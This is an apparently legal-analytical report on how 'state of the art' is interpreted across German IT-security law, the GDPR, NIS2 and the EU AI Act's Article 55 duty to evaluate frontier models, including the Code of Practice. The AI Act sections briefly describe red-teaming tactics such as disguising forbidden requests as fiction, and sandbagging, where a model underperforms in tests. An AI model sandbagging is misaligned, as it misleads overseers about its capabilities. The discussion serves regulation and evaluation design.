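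German law used a stronger verb than the EU texts. Under section 8a of the BSI Act, in force from 2015, operators of critical infrastructure had to take appropriate precautions, and these *should comply with* the state of technology. In German administrative law, "should" means "must" except in unusual cases. The effort was appropriate if it was not out of proportion to the consequences of a failure. A city waterworks therefore could not object to the price of a second control system without considering the effects of a week without water.

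Germany implemented NIS2 more than a year late, on 6 December 2025. Section 30 of the new BSI Act keeps the verb "should comply" and adds the directive's other factors. The main change is that the law now covers roughly 29,500 organisations instead of about 4,500. For critical facilities, section 31 treats more expensive measures as proportionate and still compares the expense with the consequences of a failure.

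| Provision | How it uses the phrase | What else counts |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 25(1) | Take it into account, when planning and during processing | Cost, kind of processing, risk to people |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Take it into account | Cost, kind of processing, risk to people; regular testing |
| NIS2, Article 21 | Take it into account, with relevant standards | Cost, size, exposure, likelihood and severity of incidents; ten compulsory areas |
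| BSI Act, old section 8a | Measures should comply with it | Effort in proportion to the consequences of a failure |
| BSI Act, new section 30 | Measures should comply with it and consider standards | The factors and areas of NIS2; a duty to document |

"Take into account" and "should comply" probably differ less in practice than on paper, because all five provisions let cost and risk limit the duty. But a German operator that falls short of the state of the art has to explain why its case is unusual, whereas a controller under the GDPR can argue that the lesser measure was appropriate.

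### Who gives the phrase its content

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, interprets "state of the art" in its Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 of the GDPR (final version October 2020). It says controllers must know what current technology on the market can do and stay up to date. The Board calls the state of the art a dynamic concept, so a measure that once gave adequate protection may no longer do so. Controllers may choose a cheaper measure that works as well, but the Board does not accept lack of money as an excuse for breaking the rules.

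A footnote in these guidelines suggests the Kalkar decision as a possible basis for defining the term. The footnote places the state of the art between recognised rules and scientific research, and describes it as the most effective technology on the market for the purpose. An EU body has thus put the phrase in the German middle tier, at least for data protection. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the footnote gives no argument for the comparison.

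Other guidance is closer to a checklist. In June 2025 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published technical guidance, also non-binding, on the regulation for digital businesses. For each requirement, it gives advice, examples of evidence a company could show an inspector, and the matching passages in common standards.

According to BSI's *Technical Guidelines*, the agency's guidelines are recommendations that become binding only when a user specifies them. DGUV (2026), the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, does this in a test protocol based partly on version 2026-01 of the BSI's cryptography guideline. This is a static reference, meaning it stays tied to that edition, and an outdated cryptography guideline can permit methods that attackers have since learned to break.

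Section 8a also allowed operators and their associations to propose a security standard for their sector themselves, and the BSI would confirm on request that it was suitable. The new Act continues this. TeleTrusT (2023), a guideline by Germany's IT security association, summarises a BSI draft on how to write such a standard. The writers define the scope and the protection objectives, assess the sector's weak points, analyse the risks and derive suitable measures. The standard should also say where its measures are no longer enough.

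The water industry was the first to finish its standard, which the BSI confirmed on 1 August 2017. The standard consists of an information sheet and an IT security manual, which the sector updates every year. TeleTrusT objects that nobody explained how the measures were chosen or what criteria the BSI used to accept them as the state of technology.

That objection matters because operators rely on such a standard much as gas companies rely on the DVGW's rulebook. The BSI's confirmation adds a safeguard, since a public body reviews the standard before anyone relies on it, while the DVGW's rules need no such review. But if the BSI does not publish its criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it compared the measures with the best ones available or merely found them reasonable.

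### The TeleTrusT method

TeleTrusT publishes the criteria its experts use to judge a security measure. It set up a task force in July 2015, when the German IT Security Act took effect, because the Act required the state of technology without describing it. The trade magazine GIT Sicherheit (2019) similarly complained that European legislators had supplied neither criteria nor a method. ENISA's *What is "state of the art" in IT security?* announced an English version of TeleTrusT's guideline, made in cooperation with ENISA.

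TeleTrusT's guideline defines the state of technology as the best-performing security measure that companies can buy to reach the goal set by law. The Board's footnote on Kalkar uses nearly the same definition and the same unusual English names for the tiers, so the Board probably drew on an earlier edition of the guideline.

An author first describes a measure on a standard template. IT security experts then rate it anonymously on an online platform, using set questions about how far experts recognise it and how far it has proved itself in practice. Each question has three possible answers, one for each tier, and raters must justify their choice. The tier depends on the answers as a whole. They earn points, and the average for each dimension gives the measure its position on a chart, with recognition on the vertical axis and proof in practice on the horizontal one. A panel of the task force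 discusses the result. It may reject a contribution but must give reasons, and the author can revise and resubmit it.

A defence's position on the chart shows its tier. A defence that has not yet reached the market belongs to science and research, even if leading experts are already convinced of it. When it goes on sale, it becomes state of technology. As more companies adopt it and standards describe it, it moves towards the top right, where the generally recognised rules lie. If experts lose confidence in it, it falls to the bottom of the chart, and companies should stop using it even though they can still buy it.

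UNINET's *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), a set of slides by an Austrian consultancy that contributes to the guideline, rates multi-factor authentication, for example, as state of technology. The scores, number of questions and cut-off below are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose each dimension has three questions, and an answer earns one point if it indicates research, two for the state of technology and three for recognised rules. A measure counts as a recognised rule only if it averages at least 2.5 on each dimension.

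- Recognition by experts: 3, 2 and 3 points, an average of 2.7.
- Proof in practice: 2, 2 and 3 points, an average of 2.3.

Experts largely agree that a second factor helps, but too few companies have used it for every login for long enough, so it stays at the state of technology. If its practice scores rose to 3, 3 and 2 some years later, their average would be 2.7 and the measure would become a recognised rule.

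One version of it is the code sent by text message. Millions of people have used such codes for years, so their proof in practice might score 3. Then criminals learn to persuade phone companies to move a victim's number to a new SIM card, and experts begin to advise against text messages for sensitive accounts. If recognition falls to 1.3, the codes drop to the bottom right of the chart, although they work as before. A rating based only on years of use would miss this change.

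UNINET's example of the opposite case is post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. UNINET labels the example as constructed and does not yet count the method as state of technology. That was already debatable in April 2025, since Google had turned on a post-quantum key exchange by default in desktop Chrome a year earlier. An attacker can also record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a good enough quantum computer exists, so a patient file that has to stay secret for forty years needs the new method before the market has finished testing it. Under the Kalkar court's highest tier, scientific evidence of that danger could be enough to require the precaution, but the IT security clauses don't go that far.

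### What the two scores leave out

The TeleTrusT guideline is not binding, but auditors, buyers and supervisory authorities often refer to it, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025). Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide ‘State of the Art in IT Security’* (2025) reports that the association has completely revised the text and published the new edition in German, English and Dutch. The reviewer at CyberCompare, a commercial site, found the same two-part classification in the guideline and had seen nothing comparable elsewhere.

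The method treats the Kalkar tiers as stages in the life of a product, whereas the Constitutional Court treated them as levels of strictness, and one measure could satisfy several of them. If nearly every company adopts an excellent form of encryption and nobody invents a better one, that encryption is both a recognised rule and the best available. The chart places it in a single zone, so a reader might conclude that it has dropped below the state of technology merely because it became popular. TeleTrusT limits this problem by describing standardised measures as sufficient for the legal objectives, though at risk of being overtaken.

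Drawing the line at market entry is convenient because anyone can check whether a product is on sale, but a company can sell a defence that does not work. The German Immission Control Act requires assured practical suitability, and elsewhere in the guideline TeleTrusT itself requires that a product has been tested successfully in practice. A new product with no users would not meet that second requirement at launch.

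The people who rate the measures also have an interest in the result. The contributors include employees of CrowdStrike, which sells software that detects attacks on individual computers, and the guideline has a chapter on such software. Anonymous rating and a mixed panel reduce the risk that one firm promotes its own measure, but they do less against a bias that the whole industry shares, such as a preference for buying another product when removing an old system would work better. CyberCompare's reviewer recommends the guideline as an argument for a bigger security budget, which would also benefit security vendors.

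The score does not show whether a measure suits a particular company, and TeleTrusT leaves out cost because it depends on the individual case. Expressing the result as a number can also make it look more exact than it is. *Mess- und Prüfbarkeit der IT-Sicherheit* (2025), a paper by the Swiss federal cybersecurity office (BACS), describes managers pressing for measurements of their own and their suppliers' security, and argues that security can be measured only within limits.

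TeleTrusT aims to publish a new edition every two years, with smaller changes in between, according to *State of the art*, its page on the project. This is much faster than the eight-year cycle for industrial emissions, but an attacker can make a measure useless in a week. TeleTrusT therefore tells companies that it is not enough to rate a measure once and install updates. They should also regularly compare it with the alternatives on the market, using a method that others can follow, and keep a record.

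### What courts and regulators do after a breach

Such records matter when somebody sues. In July 2019 the media reported that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that data on more than six million people had appeared online. Hundreds of them claimed compensation, including one who asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) for the fear that somebody would misuse the data. The Bulgarian Supreme Administrative Court asked the European Court of Justice how to judge the agency's security.

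In its judgment of 14 December 2023 (C-340/21), the European Court of Justice held that a data breach does not by itself prove that the controller's security measures were inadequate. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and a determined attacker may get past appropriate security. The Kalkar court similarly accepted a residual risk, although reactor operators must meet a stricter standard than data controllers, because they have to make damage practically impossible.

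But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate, because the GDPR makes it responsible for showing that it complies. The people whose data leaked could hardly prove the opposite, since they have never seen inside the agency's systems. The neighbour at Brunsbüttel could find the authority's mistake in magazines, but in IT security the defender holds nearly all the evidence. Putting the burden of proof on the controller partly makes up for this.

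A national court must also examine the measures themselves, not only how the controller meant to comply. Controllers have some freedom to choose their measures, but the court checks that choice against the specific risks. An expert report cannot be treated as the necessary and sufficient proof in every case. This is much closer scrutiny than German courts apply to the federal office that licenses nuclear storage facilities. The difference makes sense because a company, unlike the office, has no political responsibility for the risks it imposes on others.

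The controller does not escape liability merely because criminals caused the damage, but must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event. It is in a far better position to do so if it has a comparison, with its date recorded, of its measures and their alternatives than if it has only a list of installed products. Fear of misuse can count as damage, although the claimant must show that the fear is well founded.

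Data protection authorities mostly deal with older failings. In 2021, for example, the authority of Lower Saxony reported that it had fined a company €65,500 over its web shop. The shop ran a version of its software that had been out of date since 2014 at the latest. The manufacturer had stopped supplying security updates for it and had warned of serious holes. The shop also protected customers' passwords with MD5. The authority considered the effort of updating the software proportionate.

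That decision did not require a chart, because nobody in the trade defended the software any more. The shop would therefore have failed even the lowest German tier. In TeleTrusT's terms, the measure had lost its recognition, and the company had kept it for at least six years.

The British Airways case is more informative, because the missing defence was a current one. In 2018 attackers entered the airline's network with the login details of a supplier's employee, through a remote access account without multi-factor authentication. They stayed for more than two months and may have accessed the data of about 429,000 people. In October 2020 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which still applied the GDPR at the time, fined the airline £20 million. It listed measures that could have prevented or limited the attack, including multi-factor authentication for employees and suppliers. None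 of them would have been excessively expensive or technically difficult, and some were available in the Microsoft operating system the airline already used.

This resembles the test for the state of technology, since the Commissioner looked for measures that were available, effective and affordable for a company of that kind, whether or not other airlines used them. But the measures were already well established by 2018, so the case doesn't show how soon a new defence becomes compulsory after its launch. Regulators rarely have to decide that, because they can usually point to a much older measure that the company failed to adopt.

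## What do the AI Act and its Code of Practice say about model evaluations?

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires a provider to perform model evaluation "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of ...", including conducting and documenting adversarial testing, to identify and mitigate systemic risks. A provider has to start from this wording to work out its duty, because frontier model testing has few long-established methods. In IT security, by contrast, a regulator can usually name an old, well-known defence that a company failed to install.

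Of these terms, the Act defines only "systemic risk". Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts explain the others most fully in their July 2025 chapter on safety and security in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

### Article 55(1)(a), phrase by phrase

The Code's glossary gives testers little guidance, because it describes "model evaluation" only as a technique for assessing systemic risk at any stage. The purpose clause in Article 55 is more helpful because it limits the duty to tests that bear on systemic risk. Measuring how well a model translates Finnish, for example, would not count. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

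A "protocol" is a written procedure for running and scoring a test, and a "tool" is the software for it. "Standardised" probably means that the procedure is fixed and shared, so that two teams can run it in the same way. It could also mean that an official standards body has issued the procedure, but the same article uses "harmonised standard" for that. On either reading, "standardised" is in tension with "state of the art", because people need time to agree on a procedure and have not yet agreed on the newest tests. Suppose researchers discover in March that a simple change to the software around a model doubles its success at breaking into computers. The protocol that everyone settled on in January is then out of date, and the better one is not yet standardised.

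"Reflecting" modifies "protocols and tools", so the duty concerns how the provider evaluates a model rather than the result. "Reflecting" seems stronger than the GDPR's "taking into account", since a protocol can hardly reflect a method that the provider considered and rejected. Article 55 also does not mention cost.

Article 25(4) of the Act requires firms that supply parts of high-risk AI systems to provide information and technical access based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 55 uses "state of the art" without the words "generally acknowledged".

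In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, testers behave like attackers. They might present a forbidden request as a scene from a novel, or split it into ten harmless-looking questions. The provider must document this work, so the AI Office can later read what the testers tried.

The Act's recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but create no duties. According to recital 114, providers should evaluate a model in particular before they first place it on the market, and testing may be internal or done by independent outsiders, "as appropriate". Recital 115 is mainly about serious incidents and protecting models from theft and leaks, and it adds almost nothing on how to test.

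### Where the wording came from

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their use and had no duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", an earlier name for roughly the same models. Developers would have had to assess their models by suitable methods, such as model evaluation involving independent experts, and to take the "generally acknowledged state of the art" into account.

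In December 2023, the negotiators agreed on separate rules for the most capable models. The final Article 55 replaced "take into account" with "reflecting" and dropped "generally acknowledged". It also left out the independent experts, though recital 114 kept outside testing as an option. A court could infer that the legislator wanted a more advanced standard than the Parliament had proposed. That inference is fairly weak, because the negotiators met behind closed doors and under time pressure, and may have dropped the words without attaching much importance to them.

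### Which models, and since when

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (CSET, 2025). Providers of models placed on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. For general-purpose models, it left Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act unchanged and amended only the procedure for codes of practice in Article 56. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is therefore still presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

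The experts who wrote the Code worried about that threshold. In a statement reproduced on the *Safety & Security Chapter* web page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. Only a handful of models exceeded the threshold when the Act passed, but they cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. They suggested that the Commission raise it or let providers contest the presumption quickly.

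If the Commission does neither, companies well behind the leaders will have to run the same evaluations as the leaders. The change would also affect the meaning of "best practice" in the Code, which defines the term by what the providers of such models accept.

### The Code's ladder

The glossary defines three standards for methods. "Best practice" is what providers of frontier models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time. "State of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, which can include best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods beyond it. The examples in the table are invented and concern a test of whether a model can break into computers.

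| Rung | How a method gets there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | The providers accept it as the best | Every provider has its model attack one isolated computer, with ten tries per task |
| State of the art | It is at the forefront and goes beyond best practice | Two research groups and one provider use a simulated company network, with proper hacking tools and a hundred tries |
| More innovative methods | It goes beyond the state of the art and is suitable for the risk | One provider has built a test with live human defenders that nobody else has run |

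Best practice, the lowest rung, depends only on the providers' opinion. A method that university researchers and government institutes all prefer is not best practice until providers accept it. Because the Code puts the state of the art above best practice, providers can't set the standard merely by agreeing among themselves. This mattered in 2025, when industry practice was limited. CSET cited a report that found fewer than half of the firms reviewed had described substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

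However, the definition has a logical gap. If every provider adopts the simulated network and nobody has anything better, the network becomes best practice. Since the state of the art must go beyond best practice, there would then be no state of the art. A sensible reader would say that the network is both best practice and the state of the art. TeleTrusT's chart for IT security has the same problem with a defence that is popular and also the best available.

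The glossary also sets no minimum standard of evidence, so a technique that one laboratory described in a preprint last week is arguably at the forefront of research, even if nobody has replicated the result.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) came out four months before the final text and had 16 commitments for providers of frontier models, compared with ten in the final chapter. Its commitment on risk analysis listed "state-of-the-art model evaluations" among a range of sources that providers would use in as much depth as the risk called for.

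The final text has a separate measure for evaluations and requires them to be "at least" state-of-the-art, so a provider may exceed the state of the art but not fall below it. It also uses "at least" in its rules on eliciting a model's capabilities, modelling risks and estimating them. The difference from the draft may be smaller than it looks, because the draft left the details to separate documents.

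The wording on innovation also became more cautious. In the draft, a provider that showed equal or better safety by a "less burdensome" route would have improved the state of the art, and the drafters wrote that they should support wider use of its method. In the final version, alternatives that achieve "greater efficiency" only "merit consideration" for wider use. Under both versions, a more efficient method that gives equally safe results can count as an advance.

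### The evaluations themselves

Measure 3.2 of the Code sets out signatories' basic duty to test what the model can do, what it tends to do, what its surroundings allow it to do and what effects it has. The measure lists possible methods, including question sets, red-teaming and "human uplift studies", which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can notice behaviour nobody thought to look for.

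Appendix 3 of the Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and Measure 3.2 does not use the word "standardised". This largely removes the conflict between a standardised test and an up-to-date one, since a new method can be rigorous before anyone has standardised it. It is less certain that such a method would satisfy the Act, which does use the word.

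Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test. The glossary mentions large enough samples, among other things, but gives no figure. A model that succeeds at a hacking task in one attempt out of four will still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056), so a tester who stops after ten failures could wrongly report that it cannot do the task. A hundred straight failures would be much better evidence, because even a model with a 3% success rate would fail that many times in a row only about 5% of the time. Testers also have to keep the test questions out of the training data, or the model may remember the answers.

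An evaluation has external validity if its results also apply outside the test. For example, a model that can break into an unguarded computer may fail against a bank with a security team. A model may also fail a test because it has no tools, then succeed once a criminal supplies them. Providers can support external validity by recording how the test environment differs from real conditions.

A result is reproducible if others get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Providers can show this by having their results independently repeated, by giving the AI Office enough of their data and code, or by using existing technical standards for evaluation.

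### How hard the provider must try

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full abilities. Providers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid understating what the model can do. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it could. Techniques include giving the model more computing time per answer, better tools, carefully written instructions and extra training on similar tasks.

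At a minimum, the provider's elicitation has to match both what the people who might misuse the model could manage and how customers will probably use it. If the provider's risk scenario involves a criminal gang that can retrain a model and connect it to hacking software, testing through an ordinary chat window would fall short. If the provider also plans to build the model into a programming product that can run commands, the test has to include that ability, even if the criminals in the scenario would not need it.

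However, the provider writes the scenario, and a scenario with unskilled criminals lowers the first minimum. The provider must still meet the general requirement of state-of-the-art elicitation and report its method to the AI Office. Measure 4.1 gives some further protection by requiring a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation when the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable.

The test team needs people who understand both the technology and the danger, for example a biologist for biological weapons. Where appropriate, it should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, because a model that refuses a question in the test may answer it after somebody removes the refusals. If the provider relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable, the team must also test those safeguards against attacks.

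The team also needs enough time. The Code's example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods is at least 20 business days, which covers designing or adapting the evaluations, running them and analysing the results. This is not a fixed minimum, but a provider that allowed five days for a new method would need a strong justification.

### Independent evaluators, and how to do without them

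Providers must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model. These evaluators must be financially and organisationally independent of the provider, and they get the same kind of access, information and time as the internal team. Recital 114 treats external evaluation as an option, but the Code makes it the normal case.

There are two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question. Its scores on lightweight, state-of-the-art benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm. This exception helps companies that release a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but it should rarely help a company releasing its most capable model yet.

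A reference model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 need not have passed the full assessment, but the provider must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Even so, the oldest comparisons may rest on models that nobody tested to the Code's standard.

The other exception applies when a provider searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It may go ahead without outside evaluators, but it must count the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why the exception applied. The exception is reasonable while there are few experts in fields such as testing for biological weapons. However, providers judge whether candidates are qualified, so it would be a problem if they searched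 half-heartedly.

### Using a weaker method, and giving reasons

Under recital (a) of the Code, appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a provider can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk with a simpler method. For example, a hypothetical model might fail basic questions about handling bacteria even after the provider has trained it on the subject and given it textbooks. If every realistic route to a biological weapon requires that knowledge, the model's failure despite this help is enough to rule out the risk, and an expensive study with human volunteers would add nothing.

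The exception is harder to use when a model passes the easy test. Such a model may or may not be dangerous, and a provider can't rule out the danger by declining to run the harder test. "Conclusively" is also a high standard, because a new technique can reveal abilities that earlier testers missed.

It is unclear how recital (a) fits with Measure 3.2, which requires at least state-of-the-art evaluations and mentions no exception. A recital normally helps interpret a rule but does not cancel it. Samwald and colleagues also wrote that signatories should read every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. On that reading, the provider with the bacteria test has probably done enough, but it would be safer to get the AI Office's agreement before taking the shortcut.

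The "lighter-touch" evaluations that signatories run during development need not meet the full standard in Appendix 3. Signatories choose when to run them, for example after a certain amount of training. They must complete the full assessment before putting the model on the market, and again if something seriously undermines their reasons for calling the risks acceptable. The Code lists a major improvement in evaluation methods as one example. A provider may therefore have to test a model again even if the model has not changed, much as section 7d required operators of German reactors to keep up with new knowledge.

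If signatories rely on a best practice, a state-of-the-art method or something more innovative to meet the Code, Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of their reasons for choosing it and to give those reasons to the AI Office on request. They don't have to compile the reasons in one place until the AI Office asks for them.

This measure is probably the most useful for settling disputes about the state of the art, because it requires a provider to justify its method. But it does not require the provider to compare that method with the alternatives, a comparison TeleTrusT advises companies to make and record. A provider could write that its method is widely used and well understood without mentioning a better one that appeared two months earlier.

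Providers publish only summaries of their reports, and only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticised this limit because it greatly reduces outside scrutiny. Outsiders who suspect that a test was weak will often lack the details needed to show it.

### What legal weight does the Code have?

Signing the Code is voluntary, and its first objective states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A signatory that follows every measure could therefore, in principle, still breach Article 55. The March draft contained the same reservation.

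Following the Code does not give providers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume that they comply. The European Union states in recital 41 of the 2026 amendments that codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not grant this presumption, although CSET wrote in 2025 that signatories would benefit from it. Under the Act, a provider gains the presumption for the evaluation duty by following a harmonised European standard, or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt when no suitable standard is available. German gas operators who follow the DVGW's rulebook are therefore in a stronger position than providers who follow the Code.

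The same recital explains why legislators removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act and publishes the result. According to the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate. This gives signatories less paperwork and a shared vocabulary with their supervisor.

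The glossary does not bind courts either. It defines "state of the art" for the chapter, but any definition in the Act prevails over it. The Act does not define the phrase, so the European Court of Justice would have to interpret it from the wording, context and purpose of Article 55. The judges might treat the glossary as evidence of what experts and companies understood by the phrase in 2025. They could also decide that Article 55 requires more than the glossary does, or less, perhaps because "standardised" points to settled methods.

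### Who has signed, and has the Code changed?

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The list did not include Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, or any Chinese developer.

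The chapter affects fewer companies than the number of signatures suggests, because it matters only to providers of models with systemic risk, and many signatories are smaller firms. But Article 55 applies whether or not a provider has signed the Code, so it binds Meta as much as OpenAI. If Meta places a frontier model on the EU market, it has to demonstrate its own adequate means of compliance. The AI Office will probably compare those means with the Code, because it has no other text of similar detail.

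The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Providers could use it to work out what they accept as best practice. The AI Office can also issue guidance, and signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with that guidance.

In September 2026, the Commission's page still offered only the July 2025 text. The chapter's drafters had asked for regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to keep advising providers on how to comply as the field develops. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an update would apply to existing signatories only if they signed it, so a company that found it too strict could refuse.

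## Which of the three tiers does the AI Act's evaluation duty most resemble?

The EU courts will ultimately decide what Article 55 means. They interpret EU terms independently of national law, so the Kalkar ruling does not bind them. A German authority could not apply the definition in the Immission Control Act merely because the German text of the AI Act uses the words *Stand der Technik*. The tiers are still useful for comparison, because anyone interpreting Article 55 has to address the four tests that separate them.

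### How EU judges read an open term

In *Ekro* (case 327/82, 1984), the European Court of Justice held that a term in EU law normally needs one independent meaning throughout the Union, unless the provision refers to national law. Article 55 contains no such reference. Judges work out a term's meaning from the wording, context and purpose of the rules.

The wording exists in 24 languages, and none prevails over the others. In *Stauder* (case 29/69), decided in 1969, the court interpreted a scheme that sold cheap butter to people on welfare. The German text required a coupon with the recipient's name on it, while other versions required only an "individualised" coupon. The court chose the reading that burdened recipients least and still served the scheme's purpose.

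The judges decide for themselves what a term means, but they review technical assessments with more restraint, as in *Pfizer*. The AI Office would therefore have more freedom to decide whether a particular test is good enough than to choose which tier applies.

### The phrase in other articles and languages

Article 8(1) requires high-risk AI systems to meet the Act's requirements, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 50(2) uses the same phrase for providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text. They must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, and may consider the cost of doing so and the generally acknowledged state of the art, which technical standards may reflect. Article 55 requires evaluation protocols to *reflect* the state of the art. It omits "generally acknowledged" and does not mention cost.

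The difference also appears in the German and French versions. The columns below for Articles 53 and 55 follow the texts published by the Council of the EU.

| Provision | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 8(1) and 50(2) | generally acknowledged state of the art | *allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik* | *état de la technique généralement reconnu* |
| Article 53(1)(c), finding copyright reservations | state-of-the-art technologies | *modernste Technologien* | *technologies de pointe* |
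| Article 55(1)(a), evaluating models | state of the art | *Stand der Technik* | *état de la technique* |

The first row joins the adjectives of the lowest tier to the noun of the middle one, so the translators were evidently not using the Kalkar scheme. Article 55's use of the middle tier's exact name is therefore weak evidence that the duty belongs to that tier. The second row is more informative. There the English adjective meant "the most modern", and the translators used an ordinary expression for that. In Article 55 they used the established technical term, which suggests that they did not take the phrase to mean the newest thing available.

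The German and French versions also differ on "standardised". German law calls an official standard a *Norm*, and the German text uses that word for harmonised standards in Article 55(2), but it describes the protocols in Article 55(1)(a) as *standardisiert*. This favours the looser reading, in which a standardised protocol is a fixed and shared procedure. The French *normalisés* could equally describe protocols issued by a standards body. A court could not rely on either version alone.

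Another clue is in Article 51(3), which requires the Commission to amend the computing threshold for systemic-risk models when necessary so that it reflects the state of the art. The French text from the Council of the EU uses the same verb and noun there as in Article 55. In Article 51(3), the phrase refers to how far the technology has come, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and not to what is generally accepted. However, the threshold has to follow the models, whereas Article 55 is about the methods for testing them.

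### What makers of medical devices understand by it

Lawyers and engineers elsewhere do not observe the contrast between "state of the art" and "generally acknowledged state of the art", which weakens it. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines the state of the art in its 2019 edition as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. According to a note, this means what people currently and generally accept as good practice, and "does not necessarily imply the most technologically advanced solution". The maker of an infusion pump can therefore meet it with a well-proven alarm even if a competitor has just launched a more advanced one.

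The same note adds that people sometimes call this the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so ISO treats the two phrases as synonyms. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation uses the longer phrase in its general safety requirement and the shorter one in its rule on software, with no sign that software makers have to meet a higher standard.

The Commission's definition in its request for AI standards is closely related to ISO's. A court that followed these definitions would give little weight to the two words missing from Article 55 and would move the duty down to the lowest tier. But the definitions developed in product safety law, which uses conformity marks and inspection bodies. The Act's rules on high-risk systems follow that model, whereas legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models later and gave it a separate supervisor, so the Commission's definition fits Article 8,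 on high-risk systems, better than Article 55.

### The case for the generally recognised rules of technology

The word "standardised" supports the lowest tier. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) write in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that standardisation assumes stable methods, which independent parties can specify, apply and check with consistent results. Methods become stable through use, and a method that many teams have used and agreed on closely resembles a recognised rule.

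The Act's treatment of official standards supports the same conclusion. Under *Recital 121* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), harmonised standards are "normally expected to reflect the state of the art", which is almost the wording of Article 55. Committees write these standards by consensus, so if the standards normally reflect the state of the art, it has to be something a committee can agree on.

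Fairness to the provider is a further argument. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Court of Justice has held since 1984 that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. A company can find out what its industry generally does much more easily than predict which new method the AI Office will prefer.

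On the four tests, this reading would make acceptance by most practitioners decisive, require a record of use and never demand more than the trade already does. The last result is a problem because few companies build frontier models, so "most practitioners" would be largely the companies that the duty is supposed to control. These companies also lack a record of use. Bisconti and Galisai call evaluation practices immature and note that small changes in the data can cause large drops in measured performance. A rule that refers to proven general practice requires very little where no such practice exists, and EU judges avoid readings that deprive a provision of its effect.

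The argument from recital 121 is also weaker than it looks. The committees that write DIN standards also have to reflect the state of technology, so a consensus document can be written to meet the middle tier. Bisconti and Galisai propose standards that specify how to run, vary and document a test, and that require labs to report how much the results change. A new hacking test could meet such a standard, so "standardised" need not mean that every lab runs the same old test.

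### The case for the state of technology

The German definition of the middle tier combines an advanced method with assured practical suitability. Article 55 has a similar structure if "standardised" is read as excluding methods that are not ready. A method that exists only as an idea in a research paper is not a protocol. It becomes one once somebody has written it down precisely enough for a second team to run it and get similar results, even if few providers have adopted it. The provider then has to choose the protocols and tools that match the most advanced stage of development.

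The evaluation duty omits the words "generally acknowledged", which fits this reading. The Code of Practice fits it too, since it puts the state of the art beyond what providers accept as best practice. Best available techniques in emissions law are also a close parallel, because they do not depend on what most plants have installed. For data protection, the European Data Protection Board has already placed "state of the art" between recognised rules and scientific research.

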